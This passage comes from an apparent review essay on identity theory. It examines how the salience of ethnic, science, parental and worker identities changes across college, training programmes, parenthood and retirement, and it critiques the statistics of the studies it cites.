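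This is weak evidence against Ethier and Deaux's view that specifically Hispanic activities were what mattered. Hardly any of the Los Angeles students had joined an ethnic organisation (8% at four-year colleges and 3% at two-year colleges), so the study could have missed a sizeable effect. The result for ethnic organisations also fell just short of statistical significance.

### Who joins, and what joining does

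Sidanius, Van Laar and colleagues (2004) studied far more students who joined campus groups in *Ethnic Enclaves and the Dynamics of Social Identity on the College Campus*. They gave questionnaires to students at the University of California, Los Angeles, during summer orientation in 1996, before classes began, and interviewed them by telephone every year until 2000. Their analysis covered 2,132 White, Asian, Latino and Black students. At some point in college, 548 belonged to a minority ethnic organisation and 324 to a fraternity or sorority.

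Minority students who already had a stronger ethnic identity were more likely to join an ethnic organisation, which matches the start of Elena's path. Here the researchers had measured identity before the students could join anything. After joining, members felt more strongly that their ethnic group was treated unfairly, and felt they had less in common with students from other groups. Social identity helped explain some of these effects, as one would expect if membership strengthened that identity.

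Much the same happened to White students in fraternities and sororities. Those who arrived with a stronger sense of ethnic identity were more likely to join, and membership had similar but not identical effects. Remooring may therefore need only a student who wants to keep an identity and an organisation full of people who share it, and doesn't seem to require that the student belong to a threatened minority.

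But these results complicate the idea that involvement protects students from threat. In the Ivy League interviews, students with strong Hispanic backgrounds joined more activities and felt less threatened, while in Los Angeles, joining went with a greater sense of victimisation. Both could be true, because feeling threatened is different from feeling victimised. A student can be comfortable talking about her family with her friends while becoming more aware, partly through those friends, of how other people treat her group. The campuses were also very different, as white students made up only about a third of the incoming class in Los Angeles, whereas Hispanic students were a small minority at the two Ivy League universities.

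None of these larger studies traced Daniel's whole path, from threat to feeling worse about the group to identifying with it less. A Swedish study suggests that a similar path is worth looking for. In *The development and adaptive function of ethnic‐racial identity*, Reinholdsson, Frisén and Syed (2026) surveyed 674 young people two or three months before they finished upper secondary school, and again six and twelve months later. Some went on to further study and others to jobs. Among those with a minority background, ethnic belonging fell from 3.19 to 2.96 out of 4 in the first six months, then held steady at 2.98. Among those who identified only as Swedish, it dipped slightly from 2.76 to 2.66, then rose to 2.94, leaving the two groups almost level.

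The drop in Sweden came in the months around leaving school, a period that Ethier and Deaux missed in their Ivy League interviews. If the Swedish study had started in the autumn, it would have shown no change for the minority group. Tsai and Fuligni did measure belonging in high school and found no significant average change, but they waited two years to ask again, so belonging could have dropped and recovered in between.

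The Swedish figures need some caution because only 237 of the 674 people were still answering after a year, and those with a stronger sense of belonging at the start were somewhat more likely to drop out, which would lower the later averages. The fall still appeared in a statistical model that allowed for the missing answers. Reinholdsson and colleagues didn't test whether changes in young people's relationships explained the fall, so it could reflect lost ties, new experiences of being treated as an outsider, or both. To tell these apart, a study would have to ask the same people about their friends, sense of threat and identity before they left school and again within a few weeks of leaving.

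## What makes a new identity rise?

The students Ethier and Deaux interviewed were remooring an identity they had held since childhood. A student who arrives at college hoping to become a scientist has much less support for that identity. She may never have met a scientist, and probably nobody in her life depends on her being one. Identity theory predicts that her science identity will become more salient if she gets to know people through science, particularly if she would lose those relationships by giving it up.

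Going to college doesn't guarantee relationships based on a new identity. Serpe and Stryker distinguish between social structures of different sizes. Large ones, such as class and ethnicity, affect which schools and neighbourhoods a person ends up in, and those affect whom she gets to know. The smallest, called proximate social structures, are networks such as a team or training programme, where relationships rest on one role identity. A university has thousands of students, but a student can take chemistry for two years without making a friend in it. In a research training programme, she would see the same few people every week, and all of them would know her as someone who wants to be a scientist.

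### Joining and leaving a science programme

Merolla, Serpe, Stryker and Schultz tested this idea in 2012 with a panel of science students at universities across the United States. Many of the students belonged to training programmes that the US National Institutes of Health funded for minority students. The programmes varied by university, and only some required a summer of research, but all of them brought members together with other science students and required members to keep a science major. A student who switched to history would therefore lose her place and her usual reason for seeing the others.

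The analysis covers 892 students, who answered online surveys in autumn 2007, spring and autumn 2008, and spring 2009. 71% were women, 43% were Black and 38% were Latino. Only 12% were in their first year at the start, so most had already made the move to college. The transition in this study is joining or leaving a programme.

The researchers grouped students by whether, between the first two surveys, they stayed in a programme, entered one, left one, or were not in one at either point. They excluded students who switched again later and those who left college (mostly by graduating). Adding back 164 students who had switched again produced the same pattern of results.

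In each of the first three surveys, the researchers measured salience by asking students how likely they would be to tell someone new that they wanted to be a scientist. They measured commitment only once, in spring 2008, with the usual questions about students' ties to other science students. Affective and interactional commitment usually correlate at around 0.40, but here they correlated at 0.70, so the researchers combined them into a single measure. In the last survey, students rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they intended to pursue a research career.

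By spring 2008, students who had entered a programme were 0.462 standard deviations more committed to a science identity than students who had never enrolled. Those who had stayed in a programme were 0.218 standard deviations more committed than students who had never enrolled. Those who had left were no more committed than students who had never enrolled, and significantly less committed than those who had stayed or entered.

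The students who left offer some evidence against the alternative explanation that these programmes simply attract sociable people who love science. They had also chosen to join, but by spring they had no more ties to science students than anyone else. Stryker would expect this if the ties depended on the programme, but we would also expect it if those who left had never made friends there. The researchers have no measure of commitment from autumn 2007, so they can't tell whether these students lost ties or never had them.

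The figure for entrants is twice the figure for students who stayed, which is slightly odd because friendships usually take time to build. But the difference wasn't statistically significant, and there were probably few entrants.

### How much of the rise came through relationships

Entering a programme was also associated with a more salient science identity in autumn 2008. The researchers divided this effect into a part that runs through commitment and a "direct" part, which is what remains after the model accounts for commitment and earlier salience. Commitment had an effect of 0.142 on later salience. All the figures below compare students with those who never enrolled.

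| | Effect on commitment | Effect on salience through commitment | Direct effect on salience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed in a programme | 0.218 | 0.03 | 0.349 |
| Entered a programme | 0.462 | 0.07 | 0.357 |

The figures for the route through commitment come from multiplying its two steps. For entrants this gives

$$0.462 \times 0.142 \approx 0.07,$$

and the total effect is about 0.07 + 0.36, or 0.42 before rounding the parts. Measured commitment therefore carries only about a sixth of the effect of entry on salience. For students who stayed, it carries about a twelfth.

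This sum is only valid if the coefficients are on compatible scales. The researchers labelled them all as standardised, but entry is a yes-or-no variable, so a "one standard deviation increase" in joining a programme has no obvious meaning. The significance levels suggest that they left entry as 0 or 1 and standardised only the outcomes. In a sample of 892, a fully standardised coefficient would have a standard error of roughly 0.03, so a value of 0.357 would be significant far beyond the 0.1% level, but it was significant only at the 5% level. The gap between a student who enters and a similar student who never enrols should therefore be 0.462 standard deviations in commitment and 0.357 in salience.

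The same significance levels imply a standard error of about 0.14 to 0.18 for the effect of entry on salience, roughly what a few dozen entrants would produce. The effect could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to nearly twice the published figure, so "a sixth" is a rough figure.

Even so, the share is rather small for a theory that explains salience mainly through relationships. Timing may be one reason. A student who joined a programme in January had known the other members for only a few weeks or months when she answered the questions about commitment. Any ties she formed over the following summer could have raised her salience by the autumn, but their effect would count towards the direct effect, because the model includes commitment only in the spring.

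The questions also covered only other science students. A programme might give a student a laboratory supervisor and a graduate student who checks her data, but her commitment score would not count either relationship. The researchers controlled for whether students had a faculty mentor, but not for how good the mentor was.

Some of the direct effect may have little to do with relationships. Serpe's earlier finding about thinking and planning suggests that a student who spends her evenings designing an experiment will have a more salient science identity, whoever else is in the laboratory. A programme may also make being a scientist feel more important to her before it makes her readier to mention it, and Brenner and colleagues have tested that order separately. She will also have more to tell people, because "I'm spending the summer on a zebrafish project" is easier to say to a stranger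 than "I'd like to be a scientist one day".

### Whether the joiners were already different

Students chose whether to apply to these programmes, which then selected from the applicants. The researchers could control for earlier salience, which they had measured, but not for commitment. They argued that controlling for earlier salience also helps account for differences in commitment, since salience partly results from commitment.

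That argument is weaker than it sounds, because salience in autumn 2007 had an effect of only 0.233 on commitment the following spring. Two students with equally salient science identities could easily have very different numbers of science friends. The argument also relies on the theory that the study is meant to test.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If commitment had a stability coefficient of 0.6 between the two surveys, future entrants would have needed a head start of about 0.77 standard deviations over students with equally salient identities who never enrolled to explain the whole gap of 0.462. That seems too large. But a head start of 0.25 standard deviations, perhaps because students hear about programmes from friends already in them, would explain about a third of the gap.

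The lack of an earlier measure also prevents a fair comparison between the two directions of influence. The effect of salience on later commitment (0.233) is larger than the effect of commitment on later salience (0.142), an apparent reversal of what Serpe found in his first-semester panel, but the larger figure is probably too high. Students with salient science identities in autumn 2007 probably already had more science friends, and the model counts the persistence of those friendships as an effect of salience.

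Salience was also much less stable in this panel than in the invented example of Tom and Leah. Its stability coefficients were 0.400 and 0.382 over intervals of about half a year, compared with 0.7 in the example. According to the model, a student whose science identity was one standard deviation more salient than average in autumn 2007 would be less than 0.2 standard deviations above average a year later. Low stability leaves programmes plenty of room to change students' positions, but the effect of a single push fades quickly. Even if a student kept her commitment one standard deviation above average indefinitely, her salience would level off only about 0.23 standard deviations above average.

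The study measured only one identity, and the researchers acknowledged that they couldn't show it rose relative to students' other identities. The results therefore support the claim that relationships raise salience better than they support any claim about the order of a person's identities.

### From salience to graduate school

Salience matters in Stryker's theory because it is supposed to affect what people do. Among the 892 students, salience in autumn 2008 had an effect of 0.380 on their intention in spring 2009 to pursue a research career. Programmes had no direct effect on intention once the model included commitment and salience.

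Multiplying the effects along each route and adding the results gives a total effect of entry on intention of about 0.21 standard deviations. Around 0.16 of this runs through salience, and the other 0.05 runs directly from commitment to intention. The direct route is plausible because a student whose friends are all applying to doctoral programmes may apply as well without becoming any readier to discuss science with strangers. Counting every route that includes commitment, students' measured ties account for over a third of the effect on intention but only a sixth of the effect on salience.

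The link between salience and intention is partly a matter of wording. Researchers measure salience by asking students whether they would mention their *desire* to be a scientist, and intention by asking whether they intend to become one, so the answers are very likely to be related.

Enrolment in graduate school is a better outcome measure because it doesn't depend on how students describe themselves. Merolla and Serpe (2013), in *STEM enrichment programs and graduate school matriculation*, analysed 694 students from the same panel and found that members of enrichment programmes were more likely to enter graduate programmes in science. Science identity salience helped explain this, as did research experience and college grades. Salience also increased the effect of grades. These results suggest that, of two students with equally high grades, the one who more readily tells people about wanting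 to be a scientist is more likely to enter graduate school.

Piatt, Merolla and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Science Identity Salience in Graduate School Enrollment*, give a better idea of the size of these effects. They studied 517 Black and Latino students from the panel, all with good grades, of whom 61% went on to some kind of graduate study. After controlling for grades, research, mentoring and time in a programme, they found a modest difference by salience. A student a quarter of the way up the salience scores had a 57% chance of going on, compared with 66% for a student three quarters of the way up. The gap was larger between students who had spent every semester in a programme (75%) and those who had spent none (51%), but that comparison had no controls.

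Their results also suggest a slightly different account of what the programmes do. Taking research experience and mentoring into account reduced the coefficient for time in a programme by 47%. Adding salience and grades then barely changed it (the odds ratio went from 1.76 to 1.75), but reduced the coefficient for research experience by 31%. So in this sample salience seems to account for some of the effect of doing research, but hardly any of the remaining effect of belonging to a programme. This fits the small share for commitment in the earlier analysis, because programmes offer laboratory work as well as friends.

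Timing is also a problem, because Piatt and colleagues took each student's salience from the semester before she entered graduate school or left college. Many of those about to enter would have applied by then, and some would already have been accepted. Acceptance could itself raise salience, since people with a place on a doctoral programme tend to mention it. Piatt and colleagues found much the same result after controlling for how strongly students had intended to have a science career when they first joined the panel. This rules out the possibility that salience merely reflects an old ambition, but not that it reflects a recent acceptance. They don't claim that the programmes caused enrolment, and they call for randomised experiments.

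Two other studies also found that a science identity predicts what students do next. Stets, Brenner, Burke and Serpe (2017) found in *The science identity and entering a science occupation* that it was the only factor they considered that influenced whether graduates moved into a science job. In *The relationship of science identity, science self-efficacy, and psychological sense of community*, science identity was a stronger predictor of starting a doctorate than a sense of community among students.

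Good grades may convince students that they are good at science without making them any more likely to bring it up in social situations. Stets and her colleagues found evidence that students adjusted their science identity to match their grades, so those who did well came to think of themselves as better scientists. But Merolla and Serpe found that the identity's salience developed independently of grades, and in the sample of 517 the correlation between the two was only 0.017.

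### Friends from home

The number of new ties a student forms depends on both her new programme and the ties she already has. Her existing ties could either help her make friends or take up the time she needs to do so.

Serpe and Stryker found in 1993 that students with strong family ties who had moved far from home were especially likely to form close new relationships, which suggests that old ties help students form new ones. A student who is used to being close to people may look for that closeness again and know how to get it.

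Benson (2007), in *Make New Friends but Keep the Old*, found nearly the opposite for friends. She used surveys and interviews from a study that followed young people in Philadelphia to test part of Vincent Tinto's account of why students drop out. Tinto held that students have to separate from their old communities before they can become part of a college. As he would predict, students who stayed close to their old friends were less likely to report making new ones, even when the old friends were at the same college.

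The two findings are compatible. Old friends at the same college compete with new friends for a student's free time, while parents who live far away don't. Parents also offer different things from new friends, but old friends offer much the same things, so a student who already has someone to eat with has less reason to sit down next to a stranger.

Where students lived may explain a good part of Benson's result. Students who lived on campus were more likely to separate from old friends and to make new ones. A student who lives with her parents keeps seeing her school friends because they are nearby, and meets fewer people at college because she goes home after class. Her old friends may not be what keeps her from making new ones. In Tsai and Fuligni's Los Angeles study, too, the colleges where most students lived at home had far fewer students in clubs and teams. The direction of influence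 is also uncertain, since a student who fails to make friends in her first weeks may well call her old ones more often.

Neither study directly shows what happens to the salience of a new identity. A close new friendship could support almost any identity, depending on what the two people do together. A close friendship with a lab partner should strengthen a student's science identity, but one that began when two students found a flat together because they both hated their halls probably won't.

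Close ties to other students may sometimes get in the way of a new identity. *Bridging and bonding interactions in higher education* (2015) draws on interviews with 26 students in Denmark and 11 in Australia about their friendships at university, their contact with teaching staff and how they saw themselves. Close ties with other students helped them develop an academic identity, a sense that they belonged at a university. But these ties did not help them develop a professional identity, such as psychologist or dentist, which came more from contact with teaching staff. Students in close groups tended to have less of that contact.

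These are 37 people's accounts of their own lives, so they can't show how common the pattern is. They do suggest why a training programme might work better than a circle of friends who happen to study science. A programme puts students in touch with working scientists as well as with each other. In the panel of 892, students with a faculty mentor were more committed to other science students (by 0.205 standard deviations) and had a stronger intention to go into research (by 0.137), so ties to scientists and ties to other science students seem to go together, at least in that setting.

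### Does the new identity fit the old ones?

What old relationships imply about the new identity may matter more than the time they take up. In *The more (and the more compatible) the merrier*, Iyer and colleagues (2009) studied this by questioning two groups of new university students before they started and again after two months. They measured how strongly the students identified as university students, not how salient that identity was.

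Students identified more strongly with their new group if they had belonged to several groups beforehand, and if they thought being a university student was compatible with their existing identities. Both relationships remained after the researchers controlled for other factors relevant to the move. Students completed the first questionnaire before they arrived, which avoids a weakness in much of the evidence on starting college.

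Belonging to many groups could help in several ways. Someone who sings in a choir, plays hockey and goes to a mosque has more practice at joining groups, and is more likely to find at least one of these activities at her university. She is also less likely to lose all her groups at once.

Compatibility can be connected to Stryker's theory through the ties a person could lose. Suppose a student, Jess, has friends at home who think that university is for people who look down on them. Every time she acts like a student in front of them, she puts those friendships at some risk. Another student, whose friends are all at university, takes no such risk. Stryker measured commitment by the ties a person would lose by leaving a role, but Jess could lose ties by taking one up. His definition has no obvious place for this loss, though it seems to belong in the same calculation.

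Iyer and Jetten (2023) explain in *Disadvantaged-group members' experiences of life transitions* that students from poorer backgrounds were less willing to take on the new identity, partly because they had belonged to fewer groups before university and saw being a student as less compatible with those groups. Those who did come to identify strongly as students tended to have higher well-being and more confidence that a degree would improve their social position.

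Some science students may face a similar obstacle. Serpe and Stryker describe research by Lee on a summer science programme for high-school students, in which girls tended to see other science students as a different kind of person from themselves. This perceived gap accounted for part of the difference between girls' and boys' interest in science. In the same line of research, girls and boys with stronger affective commitment to a science identity had a more salient one. So if a girl makes close friends in the programme, her science identity may become more salient, and she may also discover that other science students are more like her than she expected.

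Asking students directly about compatibility has a drawback, which Chong and Banas point out in *A new look at capturing social identity compatibility*. People who already identify with a group may report that it fits them well because they identify with it. For example, a student's eagerness to leave for university could lead her both to say in August that university suits her perfectly and to identify strongly as a student in November.

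Chong and Banas propose measuring how much of a new identity is unfamiliar to the person taking it on. A student lists the qualities she associates with being a university student and those she associates with her existing identities. If she thinks of students as curious, independent and likely to stay up all night, and already sees herself as curious and independent, only one of the three qualities is unfamiliar. The measure gives more weight to the aspects of herself that matter most to her. They hypothesize that the more unfamiliar qualities an identity has, the more effort it takes to integrate and the more tiring the transition is. It would be useful to know whether this measure, taken before students arrive, predicts salience after a term.

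### Groups kept and groups gained

Findings like these belong to a wider theory, the social identity model of identity change, which is about how belonging to groups protects people's well-being during a transition. It proposes a continuity pathway, in which people keep their existing groups, and a gain pathway, in which they join new ones. The model overlaps with identity theory, since a new group usually brings new relationships, but its main outcome is how people feel. A student could become much happier after joining three societies without any change in the order of her identities.

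*Identity change and the transition to university* (2024), a University of Limerick study, tested both pathways with 153 first-year students. In October, students who had kept old groups and gained new ones had fewer symptoms of depression and were more satisfied with their lives. The researchers measured all of this at the same time, so the results could equally mean that students who felt well were better at keeping up with old groups and joining new ones.

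The researchers also measured cortisol, a hormone involved in the stress response that rises after waking. In February, this rise was larger in students who had gained more groups, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that they could cope better with stress. Only 79 of the 153 students answered the February questions, and only 41 gave saliva for the cortisol test. With 41 people, a simple correlation has to be about 0.31 to reach statistical significance, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of continuity. It is therefore weak evidence that gaining groups matters more than keeping them.

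More groups don't always mean higher well-being, either. Sonderlund, Morton and Ryan, in *Multiple Group Membership and Well-Being*, found that the benefit depended on how distinct the groups were in a person's self-concept and on whether other people valued those groups. A student who joins five societies with the same eight members may benefit little more than if she had joined one. Chang, Jetten and colleagues (2016), in *The More (Social Group Memberships), the Merrier*, suggest that the benefit may be smaller for Asians, partly because of different norms about relationships and asking for support. That would matter when applying the Limerick results to students from abroad.

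People who move to another country leave more behind than most students do, and continuity plays a larger role in research on them. Iyer and Jetten describe a study of Romanian and Moroccan immigrants in France. Those who felt rejected by people in their country of origin identified with it less. They were also less inclined to combine French culture with their own, and more inclined to give up their own. Other studies looked at people who had moved from the Chinese countryside to a large city, and at Chinese people who had moved to Australia for work or education. A clear sense of being a distinct group made them more willing to take part in the society around them, particularly if they hadn't felt much connection to it. So the old identity seems to have made it easier to engage with the new setting, much as strong family ties did in the 1993 analysis. But these studies measured attitudes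 towards taking part, and a person can be willing to join in without the new identity ranking any higher.

Most of this evidence is correlational, but Iyer and Jetten also ran an experiment with first-year students. They led some students to feel strongly connected to the people they had been before university and others to feel cut off from them, then made some students in each group nostalgic. Nostalgia improved well-being, academic confidence and interest in new opportunities among students who felt connected to their past, but worsened all three among those who felt cut off. Because the researchers assigned students to these conditions, differences in personality or social skills can't explain the result. The experiment didn't measure whether students took up new opportunities, so it can't show whether those who felt connected went on to join more groups, or whether being a student became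 more salient for them as a result.

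## Do adults' identities reorder in the same way at marriage, parenthood and retirement?

Starting college changes a student's home, friends, work and leisure within a week or so, so it is hard to tell which change affected which identity. Later transitions tend to change fewer things at once. A first child adds one role and retirement removes one, so researchers can use them to compare gaining a role with losing one. Stryker's theory applies the same principle to both, predicting that new ties raise an identity's salience and lost ties lower it.

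Some of the research on adults covers decades, which none of the student panels do. Its main weakness is that researchers rarely measured salience by asking adults what they would tell a stranger about themselves. They usually asked how important an identity was, which measures prominence.

### Marriage

Identity theorists have often studied newlyweds, but mainly to learn how the spouses' ideas of themselves change. Burke and Cast's 1997 study, for example, dealt with gender identity, meaning how masculine or feminine people consider themselves. A man's view of his own masculinity could change a lot without "husband" moving up or down among his identities.

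Waldron (2010), in *The Emergence of Pre-Professional Identity*, explains that she originally planned to interview people about becoming a husband or wife, because researchers knew so little about how any new role identity begins. She quotes Burke's own admission that his model "does not tell where the standard came from originally". (The standard is a person's idea of what it means to be, say, a wife.)

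There is also some reason to expect little reordering at a wedding today. Turner-Zwinkels and Spini (2020), in *(Mis)Coordinating identities in the transition to parenthood*, recruited 213 couples in Switzerland who were expecting a first child. The couples had lived together for more than four years on average, and a third weren't married, though most of those planned to be. Couples like these gain few new ties that depend on being someone's partner when they marry, so Stryker would predict little change in the salience of that identity. A sharp rise would count against his theory. A better test would be to follow people from before they moved in together.

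### A first child in Germany and Britain

The best evidence on parenthood comes from two national surveys in which interviewers repeatedly asked the same people how important having children was to them. They asked five times between 1990 and 2008 in Germany, and three times at five-year intervals in Britain. *The Role of Parental Identity on Reaction and Adaptation to the Birth* (Yap, 2017) examines 1,611 people in Germany and 895 in Britain who had no children when they joined the survey and later had one. All of them answered the question at least once before the birth and at least once after it.

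Yap fitted an equation of this form to each country's answers:

$$I = \beta_0 + \beta_R R + \beta_A A + e$$

Here $I$ is a person's rating in a given year. $R$ is 1 in the year before the birth, the year of the birth and the year after, and 0 otherwise. $A$ is 1 in every later year and 0 otherwise. So $\beta_0$ is the average rating before those three years, and $\beta_R$ and $\beta_A$ are how far the average was above that level during them and afterward. The table gives the ratings that the results imply.

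| Importance of having children | Germany (1 to 4) | Britain (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier years | 2.89 | 6.95 |
| Year before to year after the birth | 3.47 | 8.83 |
| Two or more years after | 3.71 | 9.30 |

The long-run rise in ratings is large, at about 0.9 standard deviations in the German survey and 0.8 in the British one. Entering a science training programme raised the salience of students' science identity by less than half as much. Men started lower than women in both countries, but their ratings rose by about the same amount.

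In Germany, life satisfaction rose around the birth and then returned to its earlier level, while in Britain it ended up slightly lower than before. The importance of having children stayed high in both countries, so its rise doesn't seem to come from new parents feeling good about everything.

Yap also compared the parents with people who stayed childless, matched on sex, age, marital status, education, income and first rating. This comparison made the estimated long-run rise slightly larger, at 0.96 points in Germany and 2.56 in Britain, because ratings otherwise tended to fall over the years. The match was poor in Britain, where the childless group started 0.65 points lower. Yap concluded that parents rated children as more important than they would have if they had stayed childless.

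That may well be true, but people usually choose whether to have children. People who lose interest in having them are more likely to remain childless, which would make the childless group's ratings fall even if childlessness itself had no effect. People who become keener are more likely to have a baby. The middle period starts a year before the birth, when many couples were still deciding, so part of the rise in ratings could have caused the birth. The questions were up to five years apart in Britain and up to nine in Germany, so it would be hard to tell whether it did.

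The wording is also a problem, because "having children" is a plan or a wish for childless people, while parents are partly rating a child they already have. Few parents will say that having children is unimportant. By the end, British parents averaged 9.3 out of 10, which leaves little room for differences between them.

This ceiling makes another of Yap's results harder to interpret. British parents who were unmarried when their child was born started at 6.4, compared with 7.3 for married parents, but in the long run the two groups reached 9.1 and 9.4. The gap narrowed in much the same way in Germany. Having a child may do more to establish a parental identity in people who hadn't already taken a step like marriage, or the married parents may just have had less room to rise.

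### People return to their own level

The same surveys also measure stability over many years, which a one-semester panel can't. Among all the British respondents, parents or not, ratings correlated at 0.64 over the first five years and at 0.66 over the next five. If a person's rating depended only on her previous one, as in the equation for Tom and Leah, the correlation over the full ten years should be about 0.64 × 0.66, or 0.42, but it was 0.61. In Germany, the correlation was 0.61 over two years and still 0.41 over eighteen.

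So each person seems to have a lasting level, and their answers vary around it from survey to survey. An unusually high score probably drifts back towards that person's usual score rather than the average person's. A fairly low stability coefficient over a few months may therefore mean that the answers are noisy, not that identities reorder easily.

Identity theory can explain why this level lasts, since people's circumstances last too. Someone who had children in 1998, for example, still had them in 2008. But the correlations don't show how much of the stability comes from relationships and how much from temperament or upbringing.

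### Making room for a new identity

Yap's results don't show what happened to parents' other identities, because people can rate their children, jobs and friends as very important all at once. The psychologists Philip and Carolyn Cowan avoided this problem in a ten-year project in the 1980s, which they describe on the website The Good Men Project. They followed 96 couples, 72 of whom were expecting a first baby, and asked the participants to divide a circle into slices showing how large a part each role played in their sense of themselves, so one slice could grow only if others shrank.

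Bradburn and Kaplan list the Cowans' work among several long-term studies of new parents. They write that, on average, becoming a family involves "dramatic shifts in personal identity" and leaves less time and energy for the marriage.

A shrinking slice is easy to misread, though. Suppose a woman named Priya draws one circle during pregnancy and another a year after the birth.

| Priya's roles | Pregnancy | A year after the birth |
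|---|---|---|
| Parent | 10% | 40% |
| Partner | 40% | 24% |
| Worker | 30% | 24% |
| Friend | 20% | 12% |

The 16-percentage-point drop in her partner slice is less worrying for her marriage than it looks, because the three older roles together fell from 90% of the circle to 60%. If all three had shrunk in proportion, the partner slice would have fallen to about 27%, so only about 3 of the 16 points are a loss relative to the other old roles. The worker slice also got smaller, but it caught up with the partner slice.

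A slice doesn't quite measure salience either, because Priya might tell strangers about her husband as readily as she ever did. In *Maternal and Paternal Identity During the Perinatal Period*, a review of 15 studies, Lasarte, Caceres and colleagues (2026) use "salience" for the importance of the father role relative to other roles, and "centrality" for its importance on its own. By Stryker's definitions, both are closer to prominence.

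One study in their review used the circle task with 193 expectant fathers in Australia, in the first and third trimesters, and found no significant change. Stryker would expect this, since a man whose partner is pregnant has gained few relationships that depend on his being a father. *Parental Identity Development Processes as Predictors of Personal Growth During the Transition* offers another explanation, that men may put off developing an identity as a father until the child is born. Researchers would need to follow the men past the birth to separate these explanations, but only four of the 15 studies in the review covered both pregnancy and the months afterwards.

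### Couples who mapped themselves

Turner-Zwinkels and Spini followed couples past the birth, testing them at around the 24th week of pregnancy and again about two years later. Each time, they gave each partner a large sheet of paper with "me" in the middle and 14 stickers, each naming an identity. Partners placed each sticker closer to "me" the better it described them. The researchers analysed three of the identities: parent, financial provider, and a domestic identity (housewife or househusband). The table gives average distances from "me", so a smaller number means a more central identity.

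| | Women, pregnancy | Women, later | Men, pregnancy | Men, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 2.42 | 1.38 | 2.23 | 1.44 |
| Provider | 3.18 | 3.50 | 2.81 | 2.57 |
| Domestic | 5.06 | 3.98 | 3.62 | 3.24 |

The parent and domestic identities moved significantly closer to the centre, and the provider identity didn't move significantly. On average, though, the order of these three stayed the same for both women and men. "Mother" and "father" already came first in mid-pregnancy, when neither partner had a child to look after. This fits Stryker's theory less well than the flat result from Australia does. The published analysis leaves out the other 11 identities, some of which, such as friend, may have become less central.

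The lack of change in the provider identity may hide a difference between women and men. Turner-Zwinkels and Spini pooled the sexes because they found no significant difference in how women's and men's identities changed, but that test averaged over all three identities. In the table, "provider" appears to have moved outwards for women and inwards for men. By a rough calculation from the published averages, the gap between these changes is about two and a half standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. A difference would also make sense because the share of women in work fell from 92% to 85%, while men's stayed at about 94%, and mothers who stopped working lost both their earnings and their colleagues.

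Partners' identities also seem to have become more complementary. In pregnancy, the centrality of one partner's provider identity was almost unrelated to the other's (a correlation of −0.09). Two years later the correlation was −0.25, so a partner who placed "provider" close to the centre tended to live with someone who placed it further out. For the domestic identity, the correlation went from −0.03 to −0.19. These shifts are small, and either could be chance. Still, identity theorists usually explain a person's hierarchy by her own ties, and in a couple her partner's hierarchy matters too, because she has to collect the baby if he won't leave work early.

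Where people placed "parent" during pregnancy only weakly predicted where they placed it later. The correlation was 0.17 for women and 0.16 for men, compared with 0.56 and 0.44 for the domestic identity. This is partly because so many people ended up putting "parent" right next to "me" that little variation was left to predict. Like the closed environments that Stets and Serpe describe, having a baby imposes one identity on nearly everyone, whatever they felt about it beforehand.

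About 22% of participants didn't return for the second round, and they had placed all three identities closer to the centre than those who returned. The comparison over time uses only those who returned, so dropout didn't cause the movement, but the identities of those who left had less room to move inwards.

### What a salient mother identity does

Nuttbrock and Freudiger (1991) studied how identity salience affects first-time mothers' behaviour, not how salience changes. According to Serpe and Stryker, women with a more salient mother identity did more mothering, gave up more of the rest of their lives for it, and asked husbands, relatives and friends for less help.

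The first two results match what Stryker's theory predicts about role choice. The third is slightly harder to explain with the theory. Asking for help is one of the main ways a new mother gets to know other people as a mother, so a woman who insists on doing everything herself may end up with fewer ties that depend on the role. Her identity as a mother would then be very salient even though she had rather little interactional commitment to it. Perhaps the tie to the baby is strong enough to make up for this. The usual questions about commitment give a lot of weight to how many people someone knows through a role, so they may measure commitment to parenthood poorly.

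The mother identity can be salient before the baby is born. In *Transition to Motherhood During First Pregnancy*, Marzoni interviewed 60 pregnant women and used their family backgrounds, current social positions and experiences of pregnancy to try to explain why the identity was already more salient for some than for others. The interviews don't show whether it had become more salient since conception.

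### Starting work

Starting work might be the adult counterpart of starting college, since a new job also supplies colleagues and a timetable. But Stets, Brenner, Burke and Serpe's result about graduates and science jobs concerns how identity affects the job. Further surveys after those graduates had started work would be needed to show how the jobs affected the identity.

Waldron's research suggests what might happen when an identity first forms. When she had to postpone her interviews about marriage, she analysed texts that 189 undergraduate business students had written about being business students. She concluded that managing other people's impressions was the main thing driving the early formation of their professional identity. The students mostly valued the role for what it could get them.

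If so, a new identity could become salient well before it becomes important. A student who wants an internship has good reason to tell strangers that she is going into finance, even if she doesn't yet think of herself as a finance person. This resembles Stryker and Serpe's finding that academic identities could be salient without being central. Measures of importance, which dominate the research on adults, might therefore miss the first stage of a new identity. But Waldron's students wrote at only one point, so we can't tell from her data whether the new identity later became important to them.

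### Retirement

Retirement looks like a good test of what happens when people lose a role. Many of a worker's colleagues and customers deal with her only because of her job, and most of that contact ends on a date everyone knows in advance. Unless she replaces those ties, her worker identity should become less salient.

*Change and persistence of personal identities after the transition to retirement* (2010) reports a survey of 792 people in Switzerland aged 58 to 70, of whom 443 had retired. They rated how important their profession, family roles, personal values and other attributes were in describing themselves. Retired people still rated their profession as important, and whether someone had retired did not predict that rating.

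With groups the size of those in the Swiss survey, a simple comparison has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. Among parents in Yap's study, the importance of having children rose by at least four times that after a first child. If retirement reduced the importance of people's professions by anything close to that amount, the Swiss survey should have detected it.

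However, this is a single survey that compares different people rather than following the same people through retirement. Those who care most about their work may retire later, but that would make retired people seem less attached to their professions, which the survey did not find. A difference between generations is a bigger concern. The retired people were probably older on average, and if their generation had always cared more about their professions, the comparison could hide a real decline in attachment after retirement.

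Reitzes, Mutran and Fernandez (1996) studied self-esteem after retirement through telephone interviews with 300 retired workers in North Carolina. The workers' self-esteem didn't fall when they retired, and those who had been more committed to the worker role beforehand tended to have higher self-esteem afterwards. This suggests that retirement doesn't simply destroy the worker identity, because the people who had invested most in it should then have suffered most. But their self-esteem may have come from successful careers, in which case it is weak evidence about whether the identity survived.

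A former identity may survive because people find new uses for it. Miron et al. (2021) studied recently retired academics and found that keeping or reworking parts of their old identities was more common than actively looking for new connections. Some distanced themselves from academic life, and some felt that they no longer fitted in. But keeping an old identity is unusually easy for academics, because a retired historian, unlike a retired train driver, can continue their old work.

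### Why losing a role may not undo the effect of gaining it

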